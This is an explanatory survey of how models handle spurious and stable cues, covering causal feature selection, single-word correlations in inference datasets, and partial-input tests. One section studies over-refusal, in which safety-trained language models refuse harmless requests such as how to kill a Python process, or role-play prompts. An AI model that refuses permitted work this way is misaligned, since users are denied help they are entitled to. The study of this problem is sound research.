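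The results for more flexible models, such as neural networks, are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that incurs almost no penalty and behaves like the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data, yet relies on the unstable cues in settings that differ enough from those in training. If those cues have reversed, it is almost always wrong. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model, but the penalty would do little to prevent it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the practical version can miss the stable cue even in simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

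### Sixteen tests of causal predictors

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal rule on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task used tabular data about people or institutions from several domains, which are groups whose data differ. To predict income, for example, they trained models on data from most of the United States and tested them on data from New England. The domains were racial groups for diabetes and levels of education for unemployment.

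For each task, they compared three sets of features. The causal set contained only features that almost certainly influence the answer and that the answer is unlikely to influence. The arguably causal set added features that plausibly influence the answer, including some, like obesity, that the answer may also influence. The third set contained all the features.

On all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate both inside and outside the training domains, within the margin of error. They also lost significantly less accuracy between domains on seven tasks. The loss was smaller with just the causal features on one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave the more common answer for everyone.

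The gaps varied widely, from about one percentage point at most for diabetes to far more for income. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, slides for a 2026 conference, report accuracies for several kinds of model using the same three sets of features:

| Model | Tested on | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Training domains | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
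| Boosted decision trees | New domains | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | Training domains | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Neural network | New domains | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Training domains | 67.9% | 68.2% | 71.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | New domains | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

The decision trees, the most accurate of these models, gained 4.0 points in the training domains and 7.1 in new ones when they used all the features instead of only the causal ones. The arguably causal features accounted for 6.8 of those 7.1 points. The neural network did slightly better in new domains when it used only the causal and arguably causal features. This is strong evidence against relying only on proven causes, but much weaker evidence for adding features that nobody considers causes.

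The strict causal sets were also very small. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted five of 7,491 features as causal. On seven of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Such a model has too little information to predict well, however stable its cues are.

Five tasks included features that were clearly effects of the answer, such as the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year when the task was to predict unemployment. By themselves, these features were no better than always giving the most common answer in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks.

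### Why the other features helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the tests did not meet the conditions of the causal theory. Under the theory, the relation between an answer and its causes should stay the same if the model has all the causes, but real datasets rarely include them all. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's measurements for income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features whose relation to the answer had changed most were labeled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth for income. For many non-causal features, that relation had hardly changed, so a model with all the features had additional stable cues to use.

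Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise

where x is the causal feature and the r's are non-causal ones. They trained with s = 1. When s was still 1 in testing, the model with all the features did better, and when s was −1, the model with only x did better. The simulation says more about stability than about causes, because the equation would be the same if the r's were causes whose effects had reversed.

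The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, and that data of this kind seldom meet its assumptions. They also note that causal relations are often local. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. A cue is therefore not guaranteed to be stable just because it is a cause. When Nastl and Hardt predicted whether students at a new school would answer a question correctly, accuracy improved after they left out the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

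A hidden third factor can explain why features that are neither causes nor effects sometimes help. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a factor that influences both the input and the answer and differs between settings. Suppose Y = X + 10 in one state and Y = X in another, because their rules differ. If X takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in the first state and 6, 7 and 8 in the second, a straight line fitted to all six points slopes downward, by about 0.8 for each unit of X. A model trained on the pooled data would predict that Y falls as X rises, although Y rises with X within each state. A cue that identifies the state corrects this error, even if the cue itself has no effect on Y.

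The metal token is this kind of cue because it reveals the hospital. But a stand-in for a hidden factor helps only in settings whose consequences the model has had a chance to learn, which is why knowing the hospital did not help in Indiana.

A causal approach can still help when its assumptions roughly hold. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that uses estimated causal relations to construct new features for a model. The method outperformed others under small and moderate changes in how the answer depended on its causes, but not under large ones.

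### When people act on the prediction

Causal knowledge is most valuable when people will act on a prediction, because their actions can change what the cue means. Nastl and Hardt recount a well-known case from the 1990s where researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so they could stay at home. Patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk.

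Asthma was an accurate cue as long as hospitals kept this policy. A doctor who used it to send patients home would have taken away the treatment that made it accurate. Someone had to know why these patients survived to see the danger. The data came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, but the policy was common among them, so checking whether the cue was stable across hospitals would probably have found nothing wrong.

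### Using an unstable cue safely

A model that ignores every unstable cue loses whatever those cues could contribute in each new setting. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose keeping such a cue and relearning its meaning each time. Their method needs no correct labels from the new setting:

1. In the training settings, train a predictor on stable cues only, and adjust it until its probabilities match the actual frequencies.
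2. In the new setting, use it to guess the labels of many unlabeled cases.
3. Train a second predictor to infer these guesses from the unstable cue.
4. Correct the second predictor for the errors in the guesses.
5. Combine the two predictors.

The correction in step 4 works because the errors in the guesses follow a known pattern. Write ε₁ for the share of true positives that the first predictor guesses correctly and ε₀ for the share of true negatives. Then

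P(positive | cue) = (P(guessed positive | cue) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

For the colored digits, let the positive label be "5–9". Guesses based on shape are right 75% of the time for either label. If 30% of the red digits in a new setting receive the guess "5–9", the true share with that label is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.05/0.50, or 10%. Most red digits in the training settings had the label "5–9", so the relationship between color and label has reversed, and the model can detect this without any correct labels from the new setting.

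Step 5 adds the predictions as log-odds, the logarithms of the odds:

log-odds(both) = log-odds(stable) + log-odds(unstable) − log-odds(prior)

If both labels are equally common, the prior log-odds are zero. Suppose the stable cue gives a probability of 0.7 and the unstable cue 0.8. Their odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and 0.8/0.2, or 4. Adding the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, which gives 9.33, or a probability of about 0.90. If the model relearned the unstable cue and found that it now gives only 0.2, the cue's odds would be 1/4 and the combined probability about 0.37, whereas a model that kept the old meaning would still give 0.90.

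The prior matters when one label is rare, because each predictor's output already includes it. For a disease that affects 5% of patients, two independent cues that each give a probability of 50% each have a likelihood ratio of 19. Together they raise the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, or 95%. Adding the two log-odds without subtracting the prior log-odds would give 50%.

The method is sure to work only if the stable cue implies the same probability of the label in the new setting and predicts the label at least slightly better than chance. Weaker cues require more unlabeled cases, and the number needed grows as ε₀ + ε₁ approaches 1. Symptoms can fail the first condition even when their likelihood ratios are constant, because the probability of disease given a symptom changes with how common the disease is. A developer would have to correct for that separately.

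The two cues must also be independent given the label, so that the first predictor's errors are unrelated to the unstable cue. Eastwood and colleagues use two coin flips to show why unlabeled data are otherwise not enough. Under one rule, the answer is yes only when both coins land heads. Under another, it is yes only when the first lands heads and the second lands tails. The coins look the same under both rules, and the first coin predicts the answer equally well, so unlabeled data can't show which rule applies. But heads on the second coin favors yes under the first rule and no under the second. In chest X-rays, the condition would fail if the hospital with the token also had sicker patients, since severe pneumonia is easier to see.

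On the colored digits, the stable predictor was right about 70% of the time in the test setting, and the full method was right 88.1% of the time. A model trained on correct labels from that setting reached 89.9%. The method also raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on simulated data that broke the independence condition, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where nobody knows whether the conditions hold, relearning added only two or three points in each style. On a medical image dataset, all the methods did about equally well once the researchers had tuned them properly.

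## Cues that are necessary but not sufficient

The metal token on a chest X-ray means different things at different hospitals. A word can support opposite answers even within a single dataset, because its effect depends on the words around it. "Delicious" is praise in "the pizza was delicious" and part of a complaint in "the pizza wasn't delicious". Relying on one word is therefore risky even when the data haven't changed, and some researchers conclude that a model shouldn't do it at all.

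### The strict view of single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. Every correlation between a word and a label is then spurious. If xᵢ stands for the presence of a word, y for the label and k for the number of possible labels, their condition is

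p(y | xᵢ) = 1/k for every word and every label

With two equally common labels, this means each word has a likelihood ratio of 1. If 90% of the film reviews containing "amazing" are positive, the word has a ratio of 9 and violates the condition. Gardner and colleagues reason that a competent reader knows "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so judges the sentence as a whole. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. They are concerned with tests of understanding, which a model shouldn't be able to pass by spotting one word.

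They explain such correlations with a simple model of how people write examples. Suppose a word is equally common with both labels, but writers discard a share r of the examples that pair it with a negative label. The share of positive examples among those that remain is

p(positive | word) = 1/(2 − r)

If writers discard half of the negative examples, two thirds of the remaining examples are positive. Collecting more data from the same writers makes this imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

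To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is how often the word appears, p̂ is the share of those examples with a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word were uninformative. They applied it to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The three labels are equally common, so p₀ is 1/3. Because there were 28,000 words to test, the researchers divided their permitted false-alarm rate of 1% by 28,000, which puts the threshold for z at about 5. A word that appears 100 times exceeds it if 57% of its examples share a label. For a word that appears 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

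Many words exceeded the threshold. Some, such as "nobody" for contradiction, can let a model guess the label without reading the premise. Others are ordinary words, such as "for" and "to", that appeared slightly too often in neutral examples. To test whether models learn these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word and no other text. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given the words most correlated with that label than when given the least correlated ones, so it had evidently learned the correlations. But with nothing else to read, even a careful reader would rely on how often a word accompanies each label, so the test doesn't show how much the words matter in a complete sentence.

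### Correlation without dependence, and the reverse

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar in which every sentence consists of a food, "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment.

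The reverse can also happen. The table shows how common each type of sentence would be if reviewers negated half of their sentences, and if they negated one in ten:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Half negated | One in ten negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive | 25% | 45% |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive | 25% | 5% |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative | 25% | 45% |
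| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative | 25% | 5% |

When reviewers negate half of their sentences, each word is as common in positive sentences as in negative ones, so every word meets Gardner and colleagues' condition, yet changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment. When reviewers negate one sentence in ten, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, so "delicious" violates the condition and "wasn't" meets it. The sentiment still depends on both words. No one in this example is biased, since people ordinarily negate far fewer than half of their sentences.

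Eisenstein concludes that almost no real text could satisfy the condition for every word, and that a violation doesn't show whether a cue is dangerous. Judging that requires knowledge of the task. For example, a reviewer could easily dislike pizza but is unlikely to use "delicious" as an insult.

Gardner and colleagues' worry still applies in a narrower form. A rule that uses only the adjective is right whenever the sentence has no negation. It would be right 90% of the time if reviewers negated one sentence in ten, but only 10% of the time if they negated nine in ten. The correlation between "delicious" and praise is therefore only as stable as the frequency of negation. A model can avoid this weakness by also using the verb, but it still needs "delicious".

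### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate cues that don't matter from cues that matter only in combination. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation, both of which concern what would happen to the correct label if someone edited the text. Write Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) for the label an example would have if one put the cue xᵢ into it, and Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) for the label it would have with something else in the cue's place. The probability of necessity is

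PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y, context )

This is the chance that an example with the cue and the label y would lose that label if one replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y, context )

A cue's sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither the cue nor the label would gain the label if the cue were added. Averaging over contexts gives each cue a single value for necessity and another for sufficiency.

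A director's name in a film review scores close to zero on both necessity and sufficiency. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive whoever made the film, and adding Spielberg's name to a negative review doesn't make it positive. The label for the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is contradiction, and removing "not" would change it. So "not" is necessary here, but it isn't sufficient, because many hypotheses containing "not" don't contradict their premises.

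These values are averages, and a single sentence can differ from them. A film's title is usually as irrelevant as a director's name, but when a review says a film is on a level with *Titanic*, that title indicates the reviewer's verdict.

Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by taking 20 examples, using a language model to replace the cue with something else that fit, and labeling the results themselves. They estimated the necessity of negation at 0.8 and of word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, at 0.7. Overlap matters because changing a shared word usually changes whether the premise entails the hypothesis. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". An irrelevant punctuation mark scored 0. The sample was small, but the gap between that score and the other two is wide enough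 to be believable.

They did not measure sufficiency, and their formula for it is looser than the everyday meaning of the word. In Eisenstein's grammar, changing "was" to "wasn't" always flips a sentence's label, so by the formula "wasn't" is perfectly sufficient for both a negative label and a positive one. The formula measures the effect of adding a word, which can differ greatly from what the word's presence predicts. Adding "not" has less effect in inference tasks, because a neutral hypothesis usually stays neutral. For example, the premise "a man is walking a dog" doesn't settle whether the man is a doctor, so "the man is a doctor" and "the man is not a doctor" are both neutral.

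Joshi and colleagues call a cue spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, and they admit that this makes nearly every word spurious. If "spurious" instead means that a model shouldn't rely on the cue, then the director's name is spurious but "not" isn't, because a model that ignored "not" would be making a mistake.

### Testing for reliance on a necessary cue

To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue, such as a director's name, one can simply change the cue and check that the answer stays the same. This test doesn't work for a necessary cue, because the answer should change when the cue does. The alternative is to keep the cue and change the context, but that introduces new cues, which the model may handle badly for unrelated reasons.

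Joshi and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing the same models on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap. One was HANS, a challenge set built to catch models that treat overlap as proof of entailment. The other was a set of high-overlap pairs from MNLI, the dataset used to train the models.

| Model | Pairs | Correct when the hypothesis follows | Correct when it doesn't |
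|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa appears to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues point out that the HANS pairs require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences and words like "probably", which may explain part of the gap. Unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation, because it should cause mistakes in both directions, and nearly all of the mistakes on HANS were false entailments. The models seem to use the context when they can interpret it and fall back on overlap otherwise.

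### Balancing the data and erasing the cue

A common remedy is to balance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues tried this with word overlap and with a double exclamation point they had added to some MNLI examples. They trained RoBERTa only on examples with the double exclamation point, making all labels equally common, and tested the model on examples without it. They did the same with high and low overlap.

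Accuracy was about the same in both groups for the exclamation points, but not for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the correct answer was entailment, even though overlap did not predict the answer in their training data. The two kinds of pair require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

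The contrast partly results from the experiment's design. The researchers inserted the exclamation points themselves, so the two groups differed in little else, whereas high-overlap and low-overlap sentences differ in many ways. A cue that was just more common in difficult sentences could produce the same result without being necessary. The experiment does show that a model trained on a balanced dataset can still be unable to handle contexts it has rarely seen.

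Another remedy is to erase the cue from the network's representation, the list of numbers into which it converts a text before choosing an answer. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the cue in those numbers, removed the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated the process. Erasing the exclamation-point cue hardly affected accuracy. The word-overlap cue became hard to detect after about 300 rounds, and at that point accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs whose hypothesis didn't follow from the premise, but less over all examples.

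Eisenstein's four sentences show why erasing a necessary cue is so destructive. A representation that distinguishes "was delicious" from "wasn't delicious" also reveals whether the sentence contains a negation. If the adjective stays in the representation, hiding the negation requires making those two phrases look the same, even though they have opposite labels. Erasing the cue therefore also erases its combination with the adjective, which determines the label. A network could avoid this loss by storing only the final answer, since "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" would then look alike and reveal nothing about negation, but real networks store much more than that.

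For the same reason, finding a necessary cue inside a retrained model doesn't mean that the retraining failed. Joshi and colleagues tried four training methods designed to reduce reliance on a cue. Word overlap, a necessary cue, was at least as easy to detect in the model's representation as after ordinary training. The exclamation points, an irrelevant cue, became much harder to detect under two of the methods and stayed about as easy under the other two. Irrelevant cues may therefore also remain after retraining, but they are the only ones that are safe to remove.

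### Harmless requests with an alarming word

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound similar. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) named this exaggerated safety in *XSTest*, and many later papers call it over-refusal or false refusal. A well-known example is the question of how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that judged the question unsafe and refused to answer.

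XSTest contains 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe questions differ from safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". This is the right kind of test for a necessary cue, because the alarming word stays the same while the context changes. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 22% in part. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6% outright and 2% in part.

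Some of the refusals that Röttger and colleagues blame on oversensitivity to particular words suggest another cause. Asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". It had recognized the context and refused anyway. The error lies in what the model had learned to count as harmful, so reading the prompt more accurately wouldn't fix it.

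The word "kill" is relevant evidence that a request is harmful. In "How do I kill a person?", replacing it with "help" makes the request harmless, so the word is necessary. In "How do I stop a Python process?", replacing "stop" with "kill" leaves the request harmless, so the word isn't sufficient. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and "kill" is 50 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. The word then raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. That is a good reason to read the rest of the sentence carefully before deciding whether to refuse. Reading on takes very little computation, and "a Python process" shows that the request is harmless. A model trained to ignore "kill" couldn't distinguish a request about killing a person from one about helping a person.

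### How much one word changes

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals in eight openly available models. They took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one suspect word with a harmless-sounding synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unremarkable word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the fall. Language models, not people, checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Since the models had refused these requests before the change, a fall of at most 28 points suggests that one word was seldom the whole cause.

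In another experiment, the researchers added a word to harmless requests that one of the models almost never refused. Of more than 70,000 words scanned, the ten with the strongest effect raised its refusal rate by 37 points compared with neutral words. In nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The words with the strongest effects were mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, and adding one can change what a request seems to ask for. The synonym test is better evidence of a mistake because it doesn't change what is being requested.

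The rate of false refusals varies widely between models. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 340 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them, Llama-3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21% and Qwen2-VL 27%. None of the four refused a request for a definition or a plain fact about something dangerous, but Qwen2-VL refused more than half of the role-playing prompts, such as one involving a mage in a fantasy world.

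Yuan and colleagues also tested conversations of 20 prompts in which a scenario, such as an ethics course, made every prompt safe. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of these prompts, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, fully complied with just over 60%. The researchers included the scenario only with the first prompt, and each later prompt came with at most the model's last four replies. Many of the prompts would be unsafe outside the scenario, so refusing was sometimes reasonable once the scenario was no longer in the model's input.

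### Teaching a model to read the context

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces false refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, a request might open with "Explain the steps" and ask for help breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents. If the training data pair this request with a refusal, the opening phrase and the mentions of an office, a filing cabinet and documents each become cues for refusing.

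The researchers checked this by removing the harmful content from the training requests, which left questions such as how to open a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training declined 3.6% of these questions. After training on harmful requests alone, it declined all of them. When harmless requests had 80% of the weight in training, it still declined 71%. That fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the questions to be less like the originals. The wording of the refusals seems to matter too, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic refusal statements in safety-training data make models more sensitive to superficial cues.

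Xue and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer harmless requests that share their wording with the harmful ones. Their 248 examples worked much better than about 22,000 general ones. The model refused 96% of a set of school math problems, which contain nothing alarming, after training with the general examples, and 1% after training with the matched ones. On a harder set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before any safety training. But on one set of harmful requests, the share that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

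A lower rate of false refusals may therefore mean only that a model has become more permissive. To tell whether it has become better at reading context, one has to measure harmful requests as well:

| Test | Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless or permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' prompts | Qwen2-VL | 91% | 27% |
| Yuan and colleagues' prompts | Llama-3.3 | 84% | 5% |
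| Yuan and colleagues' prompts | DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 4% |
| Security requests to a coding agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 11% |
| Security requests to a coding agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84% | 1% |

Among the models that Yuan and colleagues tested, those that refused fewer safe prompts also refused fewer unsafe ones. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub figures for the two Claude models show that Haiku 5.5 refused fewer permitted requests and more harmful ones. The permitted requests were sensitive ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. A model that was only more permissive would have refused fewer harmful requests too, so Haiku 5.5 must be better at telling the two kinds apart.

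In the newest large models, false refusals have almost disappeared from some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them when developers' software called it directly, and 0.34% on Anthropic's consumer website, where it follows additional safety instructions. These figures exclude the separate filters Anthropic runs alongside the model. The company says its cybersecurity filters will still block some harmless requests because it wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities.

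## Answering from part of the input by inferring the rest

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has reacted to the word "kill" and made too little use of the rest of the request. Researchers can look for a more extreme form of this habit with a partial-input test, which withholds a whole component of the input, such as the question in a multiple-choice exam or the image that a question is about. If the model still does better than guessing, researchers usually conclude that it has found a shortcut, often by using a dataset artifact, which is a pattern that comes from how people made the dataset rather than from the task.

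A model that can answer from part of the input may still use the rest when it has it. It may also do well by inferring what is missing, which can take the same knowledge the test was designed to measure. There are therefore three separate questions: whether the model can answer from part of the input, whether it ignores the rest when it has it, and whether the benchmark still measures what it is meant to.

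### Judging a claim without its premise

The best-known partial-input tests come from natural language inference, the task of judging a hypothesis against a premise. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier trained only on the hypotheses in the SNLI dataset. It was 35 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, even though whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise. Words such as "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were especially common in hypotheses labeled as contradictions, and the classifier could use such patterns.

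Some researchers inferred that models trained on such data never learn to compare the premise and the hypothesis. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) reply that a person who saw only hypotheses would also have to rely on these patterns, yet might learn the task properly from complete examples.

Researchers trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on complete SNLI examples (premise and hypothesis) and another on hypotheses alone. The first was right on 91% of test examples and the second on 70%. The researchers then chose examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple phrase-counting model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking the ox through a green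 field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying the girl across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

A model that considered only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. The model trained on complete examples usually changed its answer:

| Original label | Label after the edit | Share the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
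| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

Each row covers 50 examples. The model averaged 73%, well below its usual 91%, so patterns in the hypotheses probably still influenced it. But the phrase-counting model scored only 16%, so obvious words in the new premises can't explain the result.

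Another 300 examples came from a related task, in which the model judges whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Suppose an audience is listening to a concert in the dark, and the hypothesis is that it is night. Learning that blackout curtains cover the windows makes this less likely, but the answer reverses if the hypothesis is edited to say that it is day. After similar edits, the model was right about three quarters of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input test is only a warning sign, since it shows that a model could ignore the context without showing that it does.

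### Giving up a conclusion when the evidence changes

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and got more mixed results. They took examples that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so the model should change its answer. They measured the model's attentiveness as the share of its answers that changed.

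Trained models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time on the inference dataset RTE, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI, another inference dataset. Strong partial-input results didn't reliably predict that models would often fail to change their answers. In reading comprehension, models trained on part of the input also did very well, yet models given the full input were more than 95% attentive.

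GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 93% with no examples in its prompt to 62% with nine. Its accuracy on ordinary test questions improved as examples were added, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the decline.

Random swaps are easier to detect than Srikanth and Rudinger's careful edits. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model that relied only on word overlap would pass a test based on random swaps. Their remedy is to add swapped pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data. This raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% without reducing its accuracy, but the model may have learned only to spot unrelated sentences. Including swapped pairs in GPT-3's prompt raised its attentiveness from 66% to 77% but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 66%.

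Both studies suggest testing a conclusion from sparse evidence by checking whether the model gives it up when contrary evidence appears. If a hypothesis by itself gives odds of 9 to 1 that the label is "contradiction", predicting contradiction is reasonable while the premise is missing. If the premise then turns out to be 100 times more probable under the other labels, the odds fall to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%. A model that still assigns it 90% has not revised its first guess. Weaker contrary evidence should lower the model's confidence without necessarily changing its answer.

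### Choosing an answer without the question

Language models can also do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four openly available models only the answer options from the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the majority baseline, the score for always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The largest margin was 33 percentage points.

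The researchers first checked whether the models had memorized the answers. They replaced all four options with the correct one, or left them blank, so that only a model that had memorized the right letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. They then had the models judge each option by itself. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models were probably comparing them. HellaSwag may have a simpler weakness. People wrote its correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style could reveal the answer.

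Finally, the researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In a sample of the answerable questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC, 42% had the same meaning as the original question when the model chose the right option, and none did when it chose a wrong one.

Inferring the question is a sound way to guess. If q stands for a possible question, then

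P(answer | options) = sum over all q of P(answer | q, options) × P(q | options)

Suppose a model sees the answer options oil, coal, trees and aluminum before it sees the question. There is a 60% chance that the question asks for a renewable resource, a 30% chance that it asks for a metal, and a 10% chance that it asks something to which all four answers are equally likely. Trees then has a 62.5% chance of being right and aluminum 32.5%, so trees is the best guess. If the model then sees that the question asks for a metal, the same reasoning leads to aluminum.

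### What models write when the question is missing

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test on 12 stronger models that can write out their reasoning before answering, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

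Writing out the reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. Longer reasoning made little further difference. One researcher sorted 180 of the written traces from three models on ARC by strategy to see how the models chose their answers, and a second researcher checked 20 of them.

| Strategy | Example |
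|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | All living things need energy to survive |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable |
| Inferring the question | It probably asks how to make results reliable |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Only the last strategy avoids the knowledge and reasoning that a multiple-choice test normally requires. It was also the only one that clearly predicted failure on ARC, where it roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

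When a model inferred a missing ARC question and chose the right answer, its question matched the original's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Part of this gap is to be expected, because a model that recovers an easy question will usually answer it correctly. The results show that models can recover missing questions, but they don't measure how much of the models' success depends on doing so. The models may also have seen these public benchmarks in training. None of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word, which makes simple recall less likely, but the models could still have remembered the questions vaguely.

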